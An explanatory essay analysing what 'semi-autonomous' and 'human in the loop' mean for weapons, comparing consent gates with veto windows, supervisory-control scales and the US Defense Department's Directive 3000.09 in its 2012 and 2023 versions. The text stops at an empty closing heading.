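# Semi-autonomous weapons and the "human in the loop" label: what counts as pausing for human input

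## The steps of an attack and the meaning of autonomy

A semi-autonomous weapon carries out part of an attack by itself and leaves another part to a person. Soldiers, lawyers and journalists often say such a weapon has a "human in the loop". These weapons date back at least to the Second World War, when navies fired torpedoes that steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The dispute over what to call them is more recent. The US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, held the first multilateral talks on weapons that might choose their own targets.

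No definition has won general acceptance since. By July 2026 the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued that people still routinely confuse the competing terms. An attack has many steps, which people and machines can divide between them in many ways. Much of the confusion comes from treating an attack as a single act that either a person or a machine performs.

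### One engagement, step by step

Militaries call an attack on a particular target an engagement, and the sequence of actions leading up to it a "kill chain". Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, uses the more literal name "detect-to-engage" sequence in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for unplanned targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Dividing the sequence into nine steps makes it easier to see whether a person or a machine does each one: search, detect, track, identify, select, decide to fire, launch, guide, detonate. A fighter pilot's attack on an aircraft too distant to see involves all nine. Paul Scharre uses that case in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* to show how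 much of an ordinary attack machines already perform.

The attack begins with a search. People decide where to point the sensors and what to look for, and Air Force doctrine warns commanders against sending sensors out without knowing what they may collect. The fighter's radar then sweeps the area and detects signals that stand out from the background. Tracking joins successive detections into a path, so the crew knows that the blip on the screen is the same one they saw ten seconds ago. If the track breaks, the crew may have to find the target again. Computers have done tracking since the late 1950s, when an American air-defence network called SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach each target.

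Identification is harder. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what its crew intends. Scharre's pilot cannot see the other aircraft, even in a picture. A computer supplies an identification, typically from radar data, and the pilot weighs it against the aircraft's altitude and speed, signals from an electronic friend-or-foe system, and a general sense of the situation.

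In other weapons, software alone identifies targets. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish arms-research institute SIPRI, explains the traditional method, which dates from the 1970s. The software checks whether a sensor reading matches a stored signature, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. It cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in use. Newer weapons also carry computer vision. Just Security reports that the quadcopters Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could identify and prioritise targets on board, although operators still picked the final target groups on their screens.

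The next step is selection, in which the pilot chooses which aircraft or group of aircraft in view to attack, perhaps from a list that a computer has ranked. Some defensive systems can select targets without a person choosing them. Aegis, which protects American ships, and Patriot, which protects sites on land, both have wartime modes in which the system engages any incoming threat that meets its settings.

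Selecting a target and deciding to fire may feel like one act to a lone pilot, but an air force can divide them among several people. Under the doctrine for unplanned targets, staff at an operations centre check the law of war, the rules of engagement, the list of forbidden targets and the likely damage to civilians and their property. They obtain any required approval, and an order then goes to the weapon's operator. This can be the slowest part of the sequence. On planned missions, the crew normally has the authority to engage. The phrase "human in the loop" can therefore refer to either an officer at a headquarters or the person who fires the weapon.

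Launch is the physical release of the weapon. A person usually commands it, but a computer may choose the moment if the timing must be exact. The missile then guides itself, and a fuze normally sets off the warhead because the last fraction of a second is too short for a person to approve the detonation.

The steps can happen in a different order. A crew can launch a weapon first and leave it to search for, identify and select a target. Much of the argument about autonomy concerns weapons that work this way.

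### Seekers, loitering munitions and data links

A homing munition is a missile, torpedo or bomb that corrects its own course towards a target after launch. Its seeker, a sensor and processor, picks up a signal from the target and uses it to steer. A passive seeker only receives signals, such as engine heat or propeller noise, while an active seeker sends out its own, such as a radar pulse, and follows the echo. One of the first homing weapons, the German *Zaunkönig* or "Wren" torpedo, ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the sound of a ship. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that submariners fired it at a ship they had already found and relied on the microphones to correct their aim, rather than sending it into the ocean to hunt for a target.

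Some seekers lock onto the target before the weapon leaves the aircraft, which engineers call lock-on before launch. If the target is too far away for that, the missile flies to a point in space and only then switches on its seeker. It has no data about the particular aircraft the pilot chose, so it will attack anything that fits its parameters. The pilot has to launch it so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Many guided weapons don't lock onto a target at all. A satellite-guided bomb, for example, flies to a set of coordinates regardless of what is there when it lands.

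A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. It differs from a homing missile mostly in endurance, and their seekers need not differ much. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile can travel 90 kilometres at a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless someone fires it at a radar already located. The Israeli Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to patrol a wide area and dive on any radar that matches its criteria.

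In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could treat loitering munitions as a class of weapon that picks its own targets, but the class has since become too varied for that. According to Just Security, human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Published specifications do not show how an army uses such a weapon. Watts and Bode caution in their catalogue of these systems, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement under which armed forces operate them.

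Whether an operator can still intervene after launch depends on the data link, the radio connection that carries pictures and status reports back from the weapon and orders out to it. The Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile has one, so its crew can give it a new target in mid-flight. A weapon without one is "fire and forget", meaning that its operator cannot intervene after launch. Work describes LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders feared that it would strike the wrong thing and never fielded it. A link would have let it get further instructions from an operator, but links cost money and an enemy can jam them.

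A designer who includes a link must decide what the weapon does when the link fails. The Switchblade's guidance could keep pursuing a target already selected.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy when he worked there, argues that people misunderstand one another because they use the word "autonomy" for three separate ideas.

One meaning of autonomy concerns the relationship of command between person and machine, which the "loop" phrases describe. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot perform a specified function without a human action. A human is on the loop when the machine performs the function by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the machine performs the function and no person can intervene.

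People also use "autonomy" to describe how complex a machine is. On this scale, a trip wire or an old mechanical thermostat is "automatic", a programmable thermostat or a self-driving car is "automated", and some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict by inspecting the code. The boundaries are vague, and a machine's complexity has little to do with how much control people have over it. For example, engineers could make a missile more complex by giving it a seeker that can tell one type of tank from another, but people would have no less control over the missile if the seeker were used only to make sure it hit the tank a person chose.

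The remaining idea is the task, which Scharre illustrates by comparing a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches, so they are about equally complex. Both also run with the human out of the loop once someone has set them, so the relationship of command is the same. They differ in their task, because a toaster browns bread while a mine blows up whoever sets it off. The mine is a military and diplomatic concern only because of its task, so the task must be part of any description that distinguishes the two.

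Calling a military system autonomous or semi-autonomous conveys very little about it. SIPRI's dataset covered 381 systems, and 277 of them could govern their own movement in some way, even if only by following coordinates an operator had entered. At least 154 used autonomy somewhere in targeting, which could mean anything from tracking a target to choosing one. The counts are nearly a decade old, but newer ones would not make the labels more precise.

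Even a single attack is hard to describe with one label. In the fighter engagement, the human is out of the loop for guidance, in the loop for selection, and somewhere in between for identification, where the pilot judges an identification proposed by the computer. "Semi-autonomous" is informative only if the speaker says which function it describes. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave up in 2012 on ranking machines by "levels" of autonomy, and a NATO policy document recommended speaking of autonomous functions instead of autonomous vehicles.

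Scharre thinks the function that matters for weapons is selecting and engaging specific targets. The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN's investigator on unlawful killings have all singled out the same function. Identifying it doesn't settle when a human has to act, and the usual terms don't make this clear either. Scharre says people often use "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" for machines that work for a time and "then stop and wait for human input before continuing". But he later puts fire-and-forget missiles in the same category, including those that can't be recalled and those that lock on only after launch. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided an operator has selected the target.

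These missiles do not pause for human input, and Work explains why it would be hard to make some weapons pause. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. Putting a human in the loop at that stage would require 40 operators, each approving or aborting one attack. Work considers this requirement absurd. The Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous even without such approval, because a person chose the group of vehicles.

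The common definition of a semi-autonomous weapon describes a machine that halts partway through its work to wait for human input. Many weapons that carry the label do not halt after launch, and some could not obey an order to stop. Nobody calls a rifle semi-autonomous because it does nothing until somebody pulls the trigger, so the time an aircraft holds its missile before the pilot fires should not count as the halt either.

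## Stopping and waiting for approval

In 2014, Scharre described a machine that works for a time and then waits for human input, which we can call the pause sense of "semi-autonomous". Read literally, this description excludes a machine that stops for a few seconds and then continues whether or not anybody has responded. But Scharre does not specify what the input is for, so a robot vehicle that stops at a fork in the road until somebody tells it which way to turn fits the description, even if it picks its own targets when it arrives.

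Scharre and Horowitz repeated the description almost word for word in 2015, but they sorted real weapons by a different test, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon engages targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". This test doesn't require the weapon to stop. Their examples include cruise missiles, which may fly for several hours after the person has decided. Their account of defensive systems uses a third meaning, that a person must "take positive action before each engagement". That is closer to requiring a pause, but a gunner who fires every round by hand also takes positive action each time, without any machine stopping to wait.

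In civilian work, "semi-autonomous" can still mean that a system stops for human input. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes a human-in-the-loop application as one that acts semi-autonomously but cannot complete any task until a person operates or confirms it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry that covers autonomous weapons, instead uses "semi-autonomous" for on-the-loop systems, which run while a person supervises. Its example of an in-the-loop weapon is a single-action pistol. Readers today therefore can't tell from the word "semi-autonomous" whether a weapon ever stops for human input.

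### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Engineers studied machines that stop for approval long before the argument about weapons began. Under what they call supervisory control, a computer runs a process and a person oversees the computer, occasionally stepping in or giving it new instructions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles that search for and recover objects. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

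According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, the two engineers built the scale by assigning the verbs "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells" to either the person or the computer. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. In paraphrase, it runs:

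1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
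9. The computer acts and tells the person only if its program so decides.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

Inagaki makes his main distinction between levels 5 and 6. The person keeps final authority up to level 5 but may lose it from level 6 upwards. The two levels look alike to the operator because, in both, the computer works out the options, chooses one and shows it to the person before acting.

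Inagaki's example of level 6 shows why a designer might want it. Some combat aircraft carry a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes the controls and flies the aircraft clear. A pilot who fails to respond may be disoriented, so a computer that waited for approval would be useless just when the pilot needed it. Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated part of the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant, with the automation at level 5, which waits for approval, and at levels 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time and level 7 the lightest mental load on the operator.

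The scale encourages people to give a whole system one number, which is a weakness when it is applied to weapons. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" for having only one dimension, and proposes rating the degree of automation separately from the degree of human control, since a machine can have a lot of both. By 2000, Sheridan had worked with Parasuraman and Wickens to refine the scale by dividing a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. A gun could then be at level 7 for detecting aircraft and level 5 for shooting at them.

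### The same distinction in targeting

*Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote to argue for a ban, sorts robotic weapons into three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A weapon with a human on the loop can do so on its own, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop, even if an operator is nominally watching.

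The qualification is sensible, but Human Rights Watch's three categories leave open how long before the attack the command may come, and whether the operator must be able to override the robot before its first shot. The organization's own account of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, shows how much this can matter. It reports that, according to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target. Peter Singer, a writer on military robots, says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. The Army's account would put C-RAM at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, where the gun fires only if the operator approves, and Singer's would put it at level 6, where it fires unless the operator vetoes in time.

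Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), drew a boundary at this point in his own scale. He adapted the research on supervisory control to targeting in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and restated the result for treaty negotiators in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At his level 1, a human deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At level 4, the program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto it. At level 5, the program selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Sharkey's levels 3 and 4 correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. His scale covers only the selection and attack of targets, so adding a human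 approval for something else doesn't improve a weapon's rating.

Sharkey considers both arrangements unacceptable. He rejects level 3 because operators tend to accept a computer's choice even when it is wrong. Level 4 has the same problem, and he argues that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody intervenes also undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. This second objection would apply even if the operator were fully alert, because the operator's doubt alone would no longer stop the attack.

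Amoroso and Tamburrini, two ICRAC colleagues, are less strict. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they want levels 1 and 2 to be the rule, but would allow level 3 for targets that people chose at the planning stage, and possibly level 4 for defending occupied sites and vehicles. They also reword level 4 so that the program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack. This is looser than Sharkey's version, which gives the operator a chance to veto before the attack, because the supervisor might step in only after the weapon has begun to fire. Scharre similarly points out that operators of supervised air defences may not know that something is wrong until the system has engaged the wrong target.

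The terms "consent gate" and "veto window" distinguish approval from veto more plainly than "level 5" and "level 4", which change meaning from one scale to another. At a consent gate, the machine waits and does not act unless a person approves. During a veto window, a person may stop the action, which otherwise goes ahead. A weapon with a veto window has a human on the loop, but a human on the loop may not get a veto window before every shot.

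### Five questions about a pause

If a manufacturer advertises a weapon that "pauses for human approval", a buyer would still have to ask which function pauses, what happens if nobody answers, what one approval covers, how long it stays valid, and whether the information shown gives the person a basis for refusing.

A weapon can pause for approval at any step from search to detonation. Human Rights Watch describes a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-1, that detects people in the border zone with heat and motion sensors and sends a warning to a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the person it has found and decide whether to fire. In this arrangement, the robot searches and detects without permission but waits for approval before firing. A robot that waited for approval to switch on its sensors and then fired by itself would also pause for human input, but that pause would protect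 hardly anyone.

The answer to the second question may depend on why the operator hasn't replied. The operator may be considering the request or may have left the desk, or an enemy may have jammed the radio link so that the request never arrived. A designer can program a different response to each case. If a weapon waits while its operator decides but proceeds when the link fails, it has a consent gate only while the link works.

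One approval can cover a single shot, every vehicle in a convoy, or anything of a certain type that appears in the next hour. Approvals in software security also vary in scope, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI models that build, attack and defend programs, separates them by level. At the "approved" level, which it calls in the loop, a person explicitly approves each action. At the "bounded" level, which it calls on the loop, a person sets limits in advance, and the machine acts freely within them while somebody watches and can veto its actions. The framework restricts bounded operation to actions that are reversible and have limited consequences, conditions no missile strike could meet. A broad approval for weapons therefore needs closer examination than a narrow one, because the person decides less about each target and leaves more to the machine, even though the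 approval screen may look the same.

Approvals can also become outdated before an attack. A commander might approve an attack on a truck parked alone at a depot, but forty minutes later the truck might be in a market. In their case for level 3, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that when people have already chosen the target during planning, the last approval is mainly a check that nothing on the battlefield has changed in a way that would make the attack unlawful. Only a late pause is useful for this. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control similarly require that the operator be able to notice changes since the planning stage and have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. A maker could partly address this problem by making each approval expire after a set time.

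A person asked to approve an action needs some grounds for refusing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate control without understanding with an example from Article 36, a British campaign group, in which a human presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates that it is time. They want operators to have access to the sources behind a recommendation and an intelligible account of the reasons for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and asks that the person form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Kaber and Endsley class somebody whose job is to accept or reject a computer's actions as already "out of the loop", because that person no longer has direct, real-time control. Engineers can therefore call an operator "out of the loop" when arms-control lawyers would call the same operator "in the loop".

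Records can show whether reviewers might actually refuse a proposal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approving an AI agent's actions is a formality, the system's real level of autonomy is higher than its settings or policy indicate. It recommends checking how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends giving reviewers proposals with serious planted mistakes, while blocking the resulting actions, to see whether anybody notices. A low rejection rate alone is weak evidence that approval is a formality, since the proposals may be good, but approval of the planted mistakes is much stronger evidence. An armed force could run the same test in a simulator.

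The function and the default determine whether a weapon has a consent gate over its attacks. A gate with a wide scope, no expiry and a blank screen would give the operator very little control, but it would still be a gate, because the weapon could not fire until somebody pressed the button.

### One screen, two defaults

Two hypothetical launchers each guard a road. In both cases, the software has found a truck, identified it as an enemy vehicle and aimed a missile at it. The operator's screen shows a camera image, the truck's position, buttons marked "approve" and "reject", and a timer counting down from ten seconds. Pressing "approve" fires the missile, while pressing "reject" makes the software drop the proposal. The launchers are identical except for a setting that does not appear on the screen. If the operator presses neither button before the timer reaches zero, one launcher holds and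 the other fires.

Suppose the software on each of the two launchers makes 100 proposals. For each launcher, the operator approves 60, rejects 10 and lets 30 time out because she is dealing with another alarm, has lost track of the situation or can't decide. The launcher set to "hold" fires only the 60 missiles she approved. The launcher set to "fire" also fires the 30 she didn't answer, for a total of 90.

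On the launcher set to "fire", pressing "approve" only sends the missile off a few seconds sooner, and only "reject" can change the outcome. On the launcher set to "hold", no missile can leave without "approve", and "reject" just clears the screen early. The "hold" launcher therefore has a consent gate, while the "fire" launcher has only a veto window. An onlooker might well say that the "fire" launcher was pausing for human input, because it too stops for up to ten seconds. A demonstration in which an attentive operator answered every prompt would not expose the difference. A test would expose it if the launcher were loaded with a dummy missile and the timer ran out with the operator out of the room.

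With "hold", the timer limits how old the picture can be when the operator decides, because the proposal lapses after ten seconds and the software has to make a new one. With "fire", it limits how long she has to object. Extending the "fire" timer to ten minutes would give her much more time to think and might let her catch many more mistakes, but an unanswered proposal would still end in an attack. Shortening the "hold" timer to one second would rush her decision, but the launcher would still need her approval to attack.

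"Hold" is not the right setting everywhere. If the launcher were protecting a barracks from incoming rockets, the 30 unanswered proposals could include one that would have saved the people inside. A commander might reasonably choose a veto window there, for the same reason that an aircraft may be designed to act without waiting for an unresponsive pilot. It would still be wrong to report afterwards that a human had approved each interception.

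### Permission to take off, arm or enter

Some weapons could stop and wait for a person's approval and still choose all their own targets. *Losing control of our humanity*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, points out that "in the loop" might mean pressing a button to start an attack or merely programming a weapon for a mission. Several kinds of request fall between these two and sound like requests for permission to attack.

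Suppose an armed drone is built to search a region and fire at any radar matching its criteria. It runs its engine checks, taxis to the runway and waits for a controller to approve take-off. If the controller doesn't respond, it stays on the ground. This fully meets the pause sense of "human in the loop", because the drone worked for a time, stopped and waited. But the controller approved only the flight. Once the drone is in the air, no person selects a radar or approves an attack on one, so the human is out of the loop for target selection.

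Permission to arm is a more persuasive case, since the drone cannot fire until somebody grants it. The maker could truthfully say that the weapon never fires without human approval. But if the drone carries four missiles, that one approval covers four attacks, on radars the approver may never have seen. A useful check is whether the person could refuse one attack and allow the others. Here, a controller who would accept the first radar but object to the second, because it stands beside a hospital, can only allow all four attacks or prevent all four. The same would be true of a drone that asked about its first target and then applied the answer to every similar target.

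Permission to enter an area can come closer to choosing a target. If the area is a stretch of sea that is empty except for one enemy warship, and the weapon attacks only warships, whoever lets it in has more or less selected the ship. Scharre points out that if a pilot dropped the CBU-105 blindly into an area, instead of on vehicles he had seen, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. Only the pilot's knowledge would differ. Permission to enter works as a choice of target only if the person giving it knows what is in the area and nothing else the weapon would attack enters before it has finished.

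Those conditions are easier to meet for a bomb that reaches its target in seconds than for a drone that searches for hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control in a "wider loop", by planning the attack. They accept that planning may be enough when people know with reasonable certainty that a target exists and where it is. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during the mission, and deeply problematic where civilians are present, especially with loitering weapons, because the circumstances that justified switching the weapon on may not last.

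The weapon waits at the boundary, before it has found anything. Even over the empty sea, it does not stop again between finding the warship and attacking it. If its attack counts as semi-autonomous, that is because a person chose the ship beforehand. This is the Pentagon's test in Directive 3000.09, and it does not require a pause.

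## Selection by an operator: the Pentagon's definition

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by whether an operator chose the target. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, although the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it. Until a new version appears, the 2023 definitions are the ones to use.

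The memorandum gives few clues about what might replace them and never mentions the selection of targets. The White House does want the military's AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system operates and take corrective action as needed. A person could do both without choosing a target or approving an attack.

### Who selected the target

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator is a person who operates a weapon or the platform that carries it.

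Neither definition mentions stopping or waiting. The operator must select the target before the weapon attacks it, but can do so an hour before launch or while the weapon is circling overhead. A drone that sends back a picture and waits for an answer can meet the definition of semi-autonomous, and so can a missile with no radio. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although people often cite it as requiring one.

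The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or group is to be engaged. The 2023 version defined it as the "identification" of a target or group for engagement. The older word made it clearer that selecting a target means deciding to attack it. The newer word is close to what a semi-autonomous weapon may do for itself, which is identify "potential targets". Software that labels an object as an enemy tank has identified a potential target, but a person still has to select that tank for attack. The department kept a proviso that operators retain control over "the decision to select" targets, so the new wording probably hasn't changed what the operator must decide, though it makes that requirement less clear.

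The directive has a third term, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". These weapons are still autonomous because they select their own targets. The definition allows for some damage before anybody intervenes, so it doesn't guarantee the operator a chance to veto the first shot. The department doesn't specify how much damage would be unacceptable.

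The directive doesn't cover several kinds of weapon, including mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand with a laser or a wire, such as a missile that a soldier steers to a tank. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

### A formation of tanks, but not a type of tank

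An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The 2012 directive didn't define this phrase, so it could be argued that every tank of a certain model was a specific group. In 2023, the Department of Defense defined it as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The definition excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank or aircraft.

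Without this limit, almost any weapon that searches for its own targets could qualify as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. For example, somebody has to load a list of radar types into the Harpy drone before it goes on patrol. If choosing a type of radar counted as selecting a target group, that person would have selected every radar the drone went on to attack, and the Harpy would be semi-autonomous.

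The new definition still leaves hard cases. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if doing so violated the law of war.

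One answer is that the operator selected those particular vehicles, which remain selected wherever they go. The drones would then have to tell them apart from any other tanks of the same model nearby. If their sensors can't do that, the drones are attacking a type of tank within an area, which the definition rules out. A stricter answer is that the selection lapsed when the tanks scattered, because the group existed only while they were together. The directive doesn't settle the matter, and it sets no maximum group size or fixed time limit on a selection.

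### What the weapon may do by itself

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets and point them out to operators. Once operators have selected targets, the weapon can rank them, time the shots and guide itself to them at the end of its flight. The list is open-ended. The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles, including some that find the target only after launch. Of the nine steps from search to detonation, a person has to perform only target selection.

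The Pentagon's definition lets the weapon time its own shots, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an operator marks four trucks on a screen, and the launcher's software holds its missiles until the trucks have left a village. It then fires in an order it has worked out, while the operator is busy with something else. The launcher is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon sense because the operator picked the trucks, but not in the pause sense, because it waited only for the trucks to move and not for a person to answer.

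The operator might change her mind during those few minutes. The definition doesn't entitle her to a second look before the missiles launch, although the directive separately requires that trained operators have clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions. Whether she could use them in time would depend on the launcher.

In 2023 the department also removed the word "control" from several places in the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement. The word remained in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where the 2012 phrase "human control" became "operator control". That change made no practical difference, since an operator is by definition a person.

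### What a weapon can do and what it is meant to do

A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a single weapon can meet both definitions. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, a capability that appears to make it autonomous. But it also appears to be semi-autonomous in use, because the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator must still make the final call once the drone has identified a potential target.

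The rules on approval resolve this overlap, which the definitions leave open, by relying on how a weapon is intended to function. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the approval that the department requires for autonomous weapons. A weapon is exempt from that requirement as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The directive's flow chart uses the same test.

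It makes sense to base the definition on intention, because no guided weapon could meet a definition that required it never to hit anything but its selected target. A missile that strays and hits the wrong ship has malfunctioned, or its crew has made a mistake, but that does not make it an autonomous weapon.

The drawback is that outsiders can't classify a weapon by examining it. An engineer who inspected an Altius could find out whether its software was able to choose and attack a target, but she would have to look at manuals, training and orders to learn whether the armed forces meant to use it that way. A change in those orders could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the drone. The department does bar commanders from using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without first obtaining that approval. But the directive doesn't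 define "mode of operation", so it is unclear when an unused ability in the software becomes a mode.

### The one clause that describes a pause

The directive provides for one pause for operator input, in a clause that covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and any other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

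Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting drone to search a ten-kilometre square for half an hour. If it finds a radar after 12 minutes, it can attack without contacting anyone. If the half hour runs out first, the drone must either give up or get an operator's permission to continue. Any pause therefore comes when the original permission runs out, whether or not the drone is about to attack. A drone with no radio could comply by giving up every time, without ever pausing for permission. A drone that did stop for permission would still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the operator would be granting more time, not choosing a radar to attack.

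In 2012 the clause limited only time. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes the addition of area to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He led the group that drafted the original directive, so his reading deserves some weight. But the commander and the operator set the limits, which could be generous.

The Department of Defense also made a smaller change. In 2012 it required the weapon to "seek" further input before continuing, and in 2023 it changed "seek" to "obtain". Read literally, the old wording might have allowed a weapon to send a request and continue without an answer, while the new wording requires a reply. The clause now describes a consent gate for continuing past the limits, not for attacking. It doesn't specify how much extra time or ground one reply can grant.

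The controls of a weapon must be easy for trained operators to understand. In another 2023 addition, the Department of Defense gives the example that they should clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. A screen that hid whether the default was "hold" or "fire", as the identical screens on the two launchers do, would be hard to reconcile with that, although the directive doesn't prescribe either default.

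These are all standards for designing and testing a weapon, and they are not absolute. In 2012, testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons stayed within their limits. Since 2023, they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

### When the radio link fails

The 2012 directive also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a drone's missiles. The Department of Defense required these weapons to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. They could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen before the link failed.

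This rule is missing from the 2023 text. Degraded communications now appear only in the glossary, in a long list of possible causes of a "failure". Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and criticised several changes, but didn't mention this one. Scharre's note on the relevant paragraph covers the new wording but not the deleted sentence.

The deletion changes little for a drone deliberately built to choose its own targets when it loses its communications link. Such a drone has an intended autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify as purely semi-autonomous. The department could have approved it even under the old rule, because a weapon that broke the rule went to senior officials for review rather than being banned outright.

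The deletion matters more for a drone that might do this by accident. Its designers once had a specific duty to prevent it, but now have a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the glossary says means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A careful designer would presumably still program the drone to hold or return home, but a tester who wanted to reject one for behaving badly when jammed could no longer cite a provision written for that situation.

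### What the label decides

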